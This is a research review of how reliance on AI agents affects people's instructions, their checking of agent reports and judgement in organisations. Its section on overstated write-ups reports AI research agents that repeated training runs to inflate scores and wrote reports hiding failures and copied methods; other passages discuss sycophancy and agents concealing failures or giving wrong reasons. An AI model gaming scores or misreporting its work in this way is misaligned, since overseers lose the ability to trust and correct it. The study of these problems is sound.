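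The study can't show that knowledge produces good instructions, because the expertise ratings depended partly on the instructions. The model rated users' expertise by how precisely they worded their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. So the finding that experts succeed more often partly reflects the fact that clear instructions work better. A smooth session may also have raised the user's rating.

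Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, and experts did only slightly better than intermediates. If the same pattern holds when people lose skill, an expert who becomes a little rusty may direct an agent almost as well as before. The serious loss would come only when they no longer had a working grasp of the subject. This is a guess, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone as their skill declined.

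In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a study of people who write software largely by instructing AI, professionals gave more structured guidance. Less experienced people more often reprompted the AI when something failed, and reported more confusion. How people handled failures depended more on their experience with coding and AI tools than on whether they were professionals. Someone who delegates all their coding gains experience with the tool but gets less practice at coding, so their instructions could get better or worse.

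### Finished work and fewer questions

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with its Claude chatbot during one week in January. In 1,209 of these conversations, the AI produced a finished item, such as code or a document. Users in those conversations were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and give examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the AI's reasoning (3.1 points). In Clark and Brennan's terms, they presented more information but did less to find and repair misunderstandings.

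Anthropic suggests that a polished result may seem to need no further questions. It adds that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that users may check the work elsewhere by running the code or showing the document to a colleague. Another innocent explanation for the figure on missing context is that people who explain more at the start leave less out.

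The data are correlational, and the two sets of conversations involved different tasks and probably different people. The data also do not measure how much any user depended on AI or how skilled that user was. The results are consistent with over-reliance on finished work but are not strong evidence of it.

Anthropic also found that users who built on earlier replies were four times as likely to notice missing context as those who didn't. It sensibly recommends continuing the conversation after the first answer. But longer conversations give people more chances to notice missing context, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit.

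### How instructions change with long use

Requests to chatbots have become less explicit over time. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. Among messages that requested a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who once wrote "translate this to English" might now write "to English". Part of the drop came from an increase in the proportion of follow-up messages, which can rely on what came before, but opening messages also became less likely to name the action, with the share falling from 67.6% to 55.4%.

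This is weak evidence that instructions are getting worse. The model can easily supply the verb missing from "To English", but the agent may have no way to find the facts missing from the newcomer's instruction. ChatGPT also had different users in 2025 than in 2023. Šekrst and Karlić took a preliminary look at messages from an online community of ChatGPT enthusiasts and found the opposite trend.

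Studies that follow individuals have found little change in how people write to AI. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The complexity of individual users' messages rose by 6% to 10%. The change across all users was about three times as large, mainly because newer users behaved differently from earlier ones. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied nearly 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users and found that people settled on ways of phrasing requests within their first few sessions, but began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

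Long-term users may get better results. Anthropic's *Learning curves* report (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after adjusting for factors such as task, model and country. The longer-term users were also less likely to simply hand the work over. Some of this is probably survivorship, because people who got poor results may have stopped using the chatbot. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that long use generally makes people worse at giving instructions.

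These records can't show what a user knew but didn't mention, so researchers could miss a gradual loss of important details from instructions. The records also mostly concern chatbots, and some date from 2023 and 2024, before people handed whole jobs to agents.

People may also tell an AI system less because correcting it doesn't work, not because they have lost any skill. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI on a task, and some pairs did not see the same view. These pairs clarified and corrected less than the others, although the researchers had expected them to do more of both to compensate. They did even less as the trials went on. The AI often failed to clarify when asked, or kept its old assumptions after a correction.

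### Does losing a skill make instructions worse?

No published study appears to have shown that losing skill makes people write worse instructions for AI. Mitchell and colleagues argue that continued use of agents erodes the knowledge people need to step in when something goes wrong. The same knowledge would help them write instructions, but this is an inference, and the evidence that experienced professionals lose skill by using AI is limited.

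The closest real case is the Finnish accounting firm that turned down a function it needed when it replaced its fixed-assets program. Its staff, who no longer understood what their software did, left out a requirement, as the newcomer does with the disputed bills. But they were buying a product, not instructing an AI system, and nobody knows whether the firm would have chosen better a decade earlier.

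The evidence about novices applies more directly to people who never learn the job than to those who learned it and then stopped doing it. Someone who joins an accounts department where an AI agent already pays the invoices may never find out that the purchasing department disputes bills by email. An experienced clerk who has stopped paying invoices might remember that for years, even after becoming slow at the task.

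A firm can also save the experienced clerk's instructions for everyone to use. Staff then don't have to remember each rule, and this may work well for routine payments. But the instructions will go out of date when a supplier changes its terms or purchasing starts recording disputes somewhere else, and then someone has to know enough to update them.

Researchers could directly test whether dependence worsens instructions by randomly assigning experienced clerks to process invoices by hand or through an AI agent for several months. All the clerks would then write instructions for an agent to process a new batch containing disputes, duplicates and unusual terms. The researchers could count what each clerk left out and run the same agent on every set of instructions to see which omissions led to wrong payments. Giving the clerks a similar test before the trial would show whether their instructions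 had become worse or had always been incomplete.

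## Can people understand and check what an AI agent reports back?

People can usually understand an agent's report, but the report alone often doesn't show whether the agent did the work properly. The same agent does the work and writes the report, so anything it overlooked in the work is likely to be missing from the report too. Experienced developers check agents' work with shortcuts that save time but can miss errors. In one experiment, AI research agents reported weak or borrowed ideas as successes, and researchers had to go through the underlying records to see what had happened.

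### What an agent has to convey

Common ground depends on what the agent reports back as well as on what the user tells it. Bansal and colleagues list five things a user needs to know: what the agent can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has had and whether it has achieved the goal.

Users easily misjudge what an agent can do, because its abilities depend on circumstances. Bansal and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT, asked to chart a public dataset about leaves, used simulated data instead. ChatGPT could sometimes browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access, so it could not fetch the real dataset that way. A user who knew only that ChatGPT could browse would have expected real data. Documentation doesn't help casual users much, since the document describing GPT-4 ran to over 60 pages.

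Advance warning matters most when an action is hard to undo. An agent that frees up space on a server might delete files that nobody has opened for months, including project documents the user had meant to review first. But if an agent announces everything, the user may miss an important update. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a company's social media and sends its user dozens of updates a day. The user misses one saying that the agent has moved a post to coincide with a sensitive industry event, and the post causes a backlash.

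Even a good plan can go wrong once the agent starts work. An agent buying office supplies may find that the cheapest shop cannot deliver until next month. If it reports this only at the end, the user has lost the chance to choose another shop.

An AI agent can easily leave side effects out of an otherwise true report. An agent asked to book a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better price. The report "Flight booked" would be accurate, but the user would have no reason to ask about a card.

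The last item, whether the agent achieved the goal, can be the hardest to check. If an agent produces a 100-page review of research, the reader can look up any paper it cites. But if the review contains nothing by a particular author, the reader cannot tell whether the agent judged that author's work irrelevant or never searched the right database. Similarly, the bank statement shows which of the 40 supplier invoices the agent paid, but not whether it looked for duplicates first.

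### Too much to read or too little to check

A report that gives the user enough information to check the work may be too long to read. A summary such as "Paid 29 invoices, held back 11" takes a few seconds to read, but the user can't tell from it whether the agent held back the right 11. A log of every file the agent opened and every comparison it made might let the user check, but few people would read it.

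More detail increases the chance of catching an error, but also the cost of checking. Suppose, as before, that 3% of tasks contain an error and that each uncaught error costs $500. The other figures in the table are also invented.

| What the user reads | Cost of reading | Chance of catching an error | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line summary | $0.50 | 2% | $0.30 | −$0.20 |
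| List of payments, with the reason for each | $5 | 50% | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Full log | $20 | 90% | $13.50 | −$6.50 |

The full log catches the most errors but is not worth reading at this error rate. It costs $15 more to read than the list and raises the chance of catching a $500 mistake by 40 percentage points, so it is the better choice only if more than 7.5% of tasks contain an error. The right amount of detail therefore depends on how reliable the agent is and how much its mistakes cost, and a user may not know either of these.

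The table also depends on the list being accurate. If the agent writes "not disputed" beside each payment without checking for disputes, even a careful reader will find nothing wrong. To check the entry, the reader needs something the agent did not write, such as the purchasing department's emails. Bansal and colleagues suggest giving users an overview from which they can open the details and the original sources.

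Links to sources help only if readers follow them, and some readers assume an answer is accurate because it has citations. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that a single, confident answer also hides the alternatives the system left out, and that the questions chatbots ask at the end usually suggest a next step rather than invite disagreement. The paper makes this argument about chatbots and does not test it in an experiment, but many agents report their results in the same form.

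### How experienced developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied how 17 developers supervise coding agents in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Dhanorkar interviewed each developer by video for about an hour in July and August 2025, and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. All 17 used agents at work at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Like the researchers, 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to take part.

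These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and they used several shortcuts in their reviews.

One developer treated the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done. He or she said they looked at the plan, objected to anything that seemed wrong and did not care what the agent did "in between". But a plan is written before the work is done, and the agent may depart from it. Relying on the plan is tempting because it is much shorter than the code. Another developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. That developer began writing more detailed plans, which leave the agent fewer decisions to make but still don't show whether it followed them.

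Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, though several acknowledged that this depends on the quality of the tests. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That is reasonable when people can state the software's requirements completely, but it works less well when the agent also writes the tests, as it did for some of these developers. If an agent takes "overdue" to mean more than 30 days old, it may use that definition in both a payment program and its test. The program will then pass the test even though it pays six suppliers early.

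Developers also skimmed the code, the agent's summary of its changes and its stated reasons for anything odd. One checked whether the work matched the agent's reasons. This can catch inconsistencies, but the stated reasons may be wrong even when they match the work. Another developer estimated that the agent gave the wrong reason for what it had done 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it did.

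When the developers worked in unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent because they had little else to go on. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Reading every line is normally the most thorough check available, but it achieves little if the reader cannot recognise errors. Developers who lost their coding skills would presumably face the same problem in languages they once knew.

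Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90%. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models from several families, when asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. A metaphor is very different from a computer program, but the result is a reason to doubt that two agents' errors are fully independent.

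One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where an error does much less harm.

The interviews also help to explain why reviewing an agent's code takes so much effort. Developers found it harder to read than their own, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the program.

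Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but their study relied on what developers said they did and did not count the errors they missed, so it cannot show how well the shortcuts work. Most participants worked for one well-resourced company and gave their agents fairly small tasks, for which a quick look is safer than it would be after a long run.

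### When write-ups overstate the results

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI produced a clear example of misleading reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarised the experiment in October. Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

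GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Yet both wrote reports implying they had succeeded.

When their ideas did not work, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Training involves some randomness, so the same method scores differently each time. If a useless method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will score about 63 on average. Someone who sees only that run may think the method adds 3 points. The models' working records show both recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

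Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups described the new methods in detail but left out that those methods were unhelpful, already known or both. A reader of such a report would need answers to several questions that the report might not raise.

| Question | Information that would answer it | What Epoch AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Could the gain be luck? | The number of repeated runs and how much their scores varied | Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in passing and only for some measures; Sol did not mention them |
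| Did the new idea cause the gain? | The score with that idea removed | The ideas contributed little |
| Is the idea new? | The earlier work it drew on | Both models barely acknowledged earlier work |
| Is the comparison fair? | The score after equal training time | Sol's method slowed training considerably |

The last row makes a large difference. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the gain from a legitimate method.

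An expert reader might have noticed Fable 5's passing mention of repeated runs and asked how many there had been. Sol's write-up gave no sign of its repeated runs, so a reader would have needed the record of what the agent did to find them, and enough knowledge of machine learning to see why they mattered.

Readers in this field may also see nothing unusual in an agent's report that leaves out its failed attempts, because such omissions are common. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular collections of software for training and evaluating AI agents and found that none reported how many runs failed.

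Newer models also left out important information. Epoch AI gave the task to GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the published method. The model got the highest score using a method based on a partial copy of the published one, but its write-up did not mention the copying. The records showed that it had searched for the published method's abbreviation in the code it was given.

This is a single, very difficult task, so it does not show how often agents overstate their results. Agents have less failure to hide when the task is easier. Owen and Bye cannot tell whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or behaving incoherently, but the reader's problem is the same in each case. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which agents concealed failures, so the Epoch AI case is probably not isolated.

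### Why people approve of agreeable answers

People often rate an answer highly because it pleases them, so users' ratings are not a reliable check on misleading reports. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much. Across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

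In one test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of the models' replies contradicted that judgement.

The published paper covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Cheng and colleagues described two of them in detail in a 2025 preprint. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person who had asked an AI system for advice. They saw either a reply that took that person's side or one that agreed with the forum's readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that the researchers set to be either sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version on ratings from 1 to 7.

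| Rating | Imagined dispute | Participant's own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | Up 2.04 points (62%) | Up 1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | Down 1.45 points (28%) | Down 0.49 points (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's answers | Up 9% | Up 9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less willing to put things right with someone else. In both experiments they preferred its answers by a modest margin, about half a point on the scale.

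These participants were judging personal advice, in which the sycophantic AI approved of the user. An agent that reports success is instead giving a favourable account of its own work. Users presumably hope to hear that the work is done, so they may well prefer a confident report to one full of doubts, but these experiments did not test that. An agent's user may also get a clear correction later, for example when a supplier complains about a missing payment, whereas someone who took bad advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was bad.

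There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Mitchell and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that some real conversations with Claude left users' beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Users rated those conversations favourably. This fits the experiments, although conversation records can't show what caused the ratings. Users were probably rating how helpful the conversation seemed at the time, before they had seen the consequences.

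### From easy approval to easier reports

Mitchell and colleagues propose that these preferences could combine with approval fatigue to make agents' reports worse over time. The process would have four steps, some with stronger evidence than others.

| Proposed step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Tired or inattentive users approve poor work | Moderate: testers were less likely to refuse the planted dangerous command late in a session |
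| Developers treat approval as a sign of good work and use it to train or evaluate agents | Partial: developers commonly train models on human feedback, but this does not show how much they use approvals of agents' work |
| Models learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve | Indirect: people prefer sycophantic answers, but the experiments did not train a model on approvals |
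| Users examine these reports even less, and the process repeats | Indirect: developers already rely on plans and summaries, but this does not show that the reports are making them less careful over time |

This could happen without developers intending it whenever they reward approval, because approval is only a rough measure of whether the work is good.

A simple calculation shows how fatigue makes that measure worse. Suppose 80% of an agent's work is good and users approve 95% of the good work. If alert users also approve 30% of the bad work, about 93% of what they approve is good. If tired users approve 90% of the bad work, the figure falls to 81%, barely above the 80% they would get by approving everything. The developer then learns almost nothing about quality from their approval. If tired users still respond to how a report looks, training on their approvals will mostly reward presentation.

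Mitchell and colleagues present the loop only as a possibility, and nobody appears to have demonstrated all of it. A developer could interrupt it by comparing approvals with an independent measure, such as whether a payment turned out to be correct. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from other AI models. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it should weaken this loop because tired users' approvals would count for less. The benefit would be smaller if those models had themselves learned from human approvals.

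Agents can also produce misleading reports whether or not their users are tired. Epoch AI's models had a score to beat, and Owen and Bye think they were probably gaming it. More alert reviewers might have caught the inflated results sooner, but they would still have needed the records of the repeated runs.

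## What happens to judgement and responsibility in organisations?

When colleagues rely on the same AI tool, each can become more accurate, but they also share more of the same mistakes, which makes a second opinion less useful. Experiments have had conflicting results on how common this is. When people send AI-generated documents without checking them carefully, that work falls to the recipients, and sometimes nobody does it. There is much weaker evidence that managers are losing their judgement or that firms will run short of experts.

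### When reviewers share a tool

Suppose three people review the same insurance claims independently, and the majority decides. Each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896,

or 89.6%. The group does better than its members because two people who are right outvote one who is wrong.

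If all three reviewers always defer to the same tool, which is right 85% of the time, each reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. The group's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 85%, because three copies of one answer contain no more information than one. A manager who tracked only individual accuracy would see the improvement but miss the group's decline.

| Arrangement | Accuracy of each person | Accuracy of the group |
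|---|---|---|
| Three people judge alone | 80% | 89.6% |
| Each defers to the tool in a random half of cases | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| All three always defer to the tool | 85% | 85% |
| Two people and the tool each cast a vote | 80% | 91.2% |

The last arrangement does best because it adds the tool's assessment without influencing the reviewers'. But these figures hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent of one another and of the tool's, and in practice some claims are hard for everybody.

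Deferring to the tool also harms the group only if the tool is less accurate than the group was. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the reviewers would do best to accept every answer, because two people and the tool voting separately would be right only 94.4% of the time. The case for independent reviewers therefore weakens as tools improve, at least for kinds of claim where someone has measured the tool's accuracy.

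Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied this effect with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received AI advice were individually more accurate, but they gave more similar answers and lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. A reviewer who would have spotted a forged receipt alone may accept the tool's answer when the tool misses it.

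Fügener and colleagues used their experimental data to simulate groups, and found that groups with AI advice were far less effective than those without it. The researchers suggest personalising the advice so that group members do not all receive the same answer, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and groups.

### Newer tests of shared error

A more recent pair of experiments found that AI help could make groups better at diagnosis. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to diagnose lung cancer from scans. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 336 of the trainees to receive AI help during a 25-minute training workshop, during the 30 diagnoses that followed, during both or during neither. They then combined the answers of every possible set of three trainees from the same experimental group and took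 the majority vote, as if each set were a committee.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The gap between the last two columns measures the loss from shared errors. It was 5.1 points without AI and only 2.3 points when trainees had AI during diagnosis. It rose slightly, to 6.4 points, when they had AI only in training, perhaps because the AI had taught them all to look at scans in the same way.

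The trainees avoided the problem in the insurance example because they did not simply defer to the AI. Those who had AI only during diagnosis went against it in 67% of the cases where it was wrong and 23% of the cases where it was right. They were also novices who were right only two-thirds of the time on their own, so they had little unique knowledge to lose, and the result may not carry over to experts.

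Committees that had the AI only during diagnosis did no better than the AI alone, which classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly (83.3%). Trainees in that group also recognised 8.3 percentage points fewer of the cancers than those without AI. Their overall accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, but a hospital might not think that makes up for missing more cancers.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement equivalent to the last row of the insurance table. A person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. With the accuracies in the insurance example, the second person would look at 29% of cases. The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate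 than the usual method, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

This comparison somewhat favours the tie-break rule, because the rule uses a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The rule did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong. People who had already reached the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed, whereas an independent second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The rule still did better overall because under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance among these decision-makers. The AI was right in 77% of cases, but people who saw its advice changed their answer only 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them.

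AI advice can also reduce disagreement before a group meets. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite.

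On questions with a right answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate, so at least part of this convergence came from better information. A committee whose members have all consulted it may therefore reach better decisions with less argument. But the committee would have fewer chances to notice a mistake that its members had all got from the chatbot. The experiment did not test this, because participants decided alone. The committee members in He and colleagues' study never talked to each other either, so we cannot tell from these studies how often one well-informed dissenter would persuade the others.

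### Would several AI models be safer?

An organisation might try to restore independence by giving its staff different AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single source with some noise.

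Part of that correlation comes from how it is measured. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias beyond ignorance. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Still, Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, also found that models tend to err together. Majority voting raised accuracy from 61% to 65.2% for models and from 55% to 61.1% for people, so adding a second model helps, but less than adding a second person.

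Spiro also looked for signs that these shared errors had spread to people, but found no detectable shift towards the models' errors among forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus after ChatGPT's release. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

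People and AI systems seem to make different mistakes, so each can make up for some of the other's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which people often knew the right diagnosis when AI failed, and groups of several people and several AI systems were the most accurate. That advantage depends on people knowing things the AI does not, and Fügener and colleagues found that people were losing this knowledge.

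### Managers who take the shortcut

In *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI* (Academy of Management Review, 2026), Lindebaum, Balasubramanian and colleagues theorise that managers can lose such knowledge over time as well as within a single decision. "Phronesis" is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which managers gain by dealing with people, seeing how decisions turn out and reflecting on them.

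In the University of Bath's account of the theory, the decline begins with intense time pressure. A manager with two quarrelling employees and ten minutes to spare asks a chatbot how to handle them. The manager then skips the conversations that would have revealed what the quarrel was about, and learns less for next time. The more often this happens, the more the manager depends on answers that aren't based on knowledge of the people involved. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling".

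According to the theory, the same tool can also strengthen managers' judgement when they know they will have to justify a decision. They cannot simply repeat the AI's recommendation, because the AI often explains it poorly. They have to fill the gaps themselves, and so they test their assumptions and consider alternatives.

Lindebaum and colleagues' account is theoretical, and they did not measure whether any manager's judgement had changed. The decline they describe resembles the vicious circle at the Finnish accounting firm. The importance they give to time pressure is less certain, because a time limit did not noticeably increase acceptance of wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. However, a 30-second limit on a puzzle is very different from a year of having too much work as a manager.

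The more hopeful path has a different weakness, because it depends on managers noticing gaps in an explanation. A manager may justify a decision to the board with a fluent explanation written by a language model. Having to justify decisions would then improve the wording of the explanation more than the manager's thinking. Researchers could test this by requiring a random half of a firm's managers to defend their decisions in person, and later comparing how well both halves handle new problems without AI.

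Surveys are a poor substitute for such a test. HR Dive (2026) reports that half of employees in a survey by GoTo, an information technology firm, said they were too dependent on AI at work, but this measures how worried they are about dependence rather than how dependent they are.

### Work that the reader has to finish

In September 2025, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance (*AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*). An example would be a ten-page market analysis that never mentions the firm's own customers. The sender saves time, but the reader has to work out what is missing.

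In an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, about 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*, respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop. Most of it came from colleagues, and 18% went from staff to their managers. Afterwards, 42% of recipients trusted the sender less.

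BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* estimates that each incident of workslop takes up about two hours, and that workslop costs $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The two dollar figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop. Applied to all 10,000 people, it would come to over $22 million a year.

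Most of the $9 million also cannot be blamed on AI. AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that each incident took about 20 minutes longer than it would have if the sender had not used AI. That is a sixth of the two hours, or about $1.5 million of the cost. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) notes that people wrote poor memos and slides long before AI. But AI makes it easier to send more of them, and the 20-minute figure would not include the time spent on the extra ones.

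The survey relied on recipients' memories and their judgement of what counted as workslop, and its cost figures leave out any time the senders saved. If a sender saved an hour and one reader spent an extra 20 minutes, the firm gained 40 minutes, but with four such readers it lost 20 minutes. BetterUp also has an interest in the result, since it sells coaching and training as a remedy.

Later research supports the complaint, but not the cost figure. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said AI moved work to the recipient, who had to verify claims, cut unnecessary text or start again. One objected to colleagues who attach a note asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, and called this "subcontracting the work to ME". Another 15% complained about unreviewed output, or about stock phrases that suggested nobody had reviewed it.

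In *Why People Create AI "Workslop"*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) blame management more than technology. They say executives feel pressure to make staff use AI while boards want smaller teams. This is plausible, although Robichaux is chief executive of BetterUp, whose business is improving management.

People may also consult their colleagues less before sending something. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), 248 US knowledge workers judged short descriptions of work situations, and using AI for a task reduced their intention to ask colleagues for help. If they behaved the same way at work, colleagues would have fewer chances to spot mistakes early. But the researchers recruited only regular AI users who did not distrust the tools, and recorded only what they said they would do.

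### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

A 2025 case shows how several people can pass on false information. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software it uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July.

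Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor there with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted journalists. The Associated Press reported in October that the errors included references to non-existent academic papers and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The quotation was the most serious error because the report was partly about whether the department was following the law.

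Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool based on GPT-4o that the department had licensed and hosted. Deloitte did not publicly confirm that the tool had invented the references, but language models are known to do this and no one has offered a better explanation.

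The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge told the Guardian that the corrected version replaced single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If he is right, the fault was not limited to the references, because someone had written the conclusion before looking for evidence.

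| Who could have caught the errors | What would have exposed them |
|---|---|
| The consultant who used the tool | Opening each source before citing it |
| A colleague who reviewed the draft | Looking up a sample of the references |
| The partner responsible for the report | Finding out whether the team had used AI, and who had checked the output |
| Officials who accepted the report | Comparing the quotation with the published judgment |
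| Rudge, after publication | Recognising that the book was implausible |

Public accounts do not show who did which job at Deloitte, so the table lists opportunities to catch the errors, not proven failures by individuals. Checking a small random sample of the references would probably have revealed that some were false. If one reference in ten was false, someone who looked up ten at random would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one, and someone who looked up 20 would have had an 88% chance.

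Rudge did not need a sample, because he knew the professor's field. An organisation loses that kind of knowledge if its reviewers know only what the tool can provide. Rudge was also an outsider, with no deadline and no reason to assume that somebody else had done the checking.

### One person prompts, another approves, a third signs

In a large organisation, a partner who signs a report cannot check every footnote and has to rely on the people who wrote and reviewed it. This normally works because people usually have some reason to believe what they write. When an AI tool drafts a sentence, the reviewer and the partner may still assume that somebody had a reason to believe it, even if nobody did.

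The knowledge needed to catch an error is also spread among the people who work on a report. The person who prompted the tool knows which passages it wrote and which sources nobody opened. The reviewer may know the subject but not how the text was produced. The person who signs the report has the authority to stop it, but may not know the subject or how the text was produced.

The checking formula from earlier shows how each of them can reasonably leave the job to someone else. In the example with a 3% error rate and a $500 loss per error, a check that cost $5 prevented an average loss of $7.50. But if the reviewer believes the writer has already caught half of the errors, a second check would prevent an average loss of only $3.75, which is less than it costs. The writer may skip the first check for the same reason, expecting the reviewer to do it. If both skip the check, the average loss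 is $15 per document. One check would have reduced the total to $12.50, including the cost of the check.

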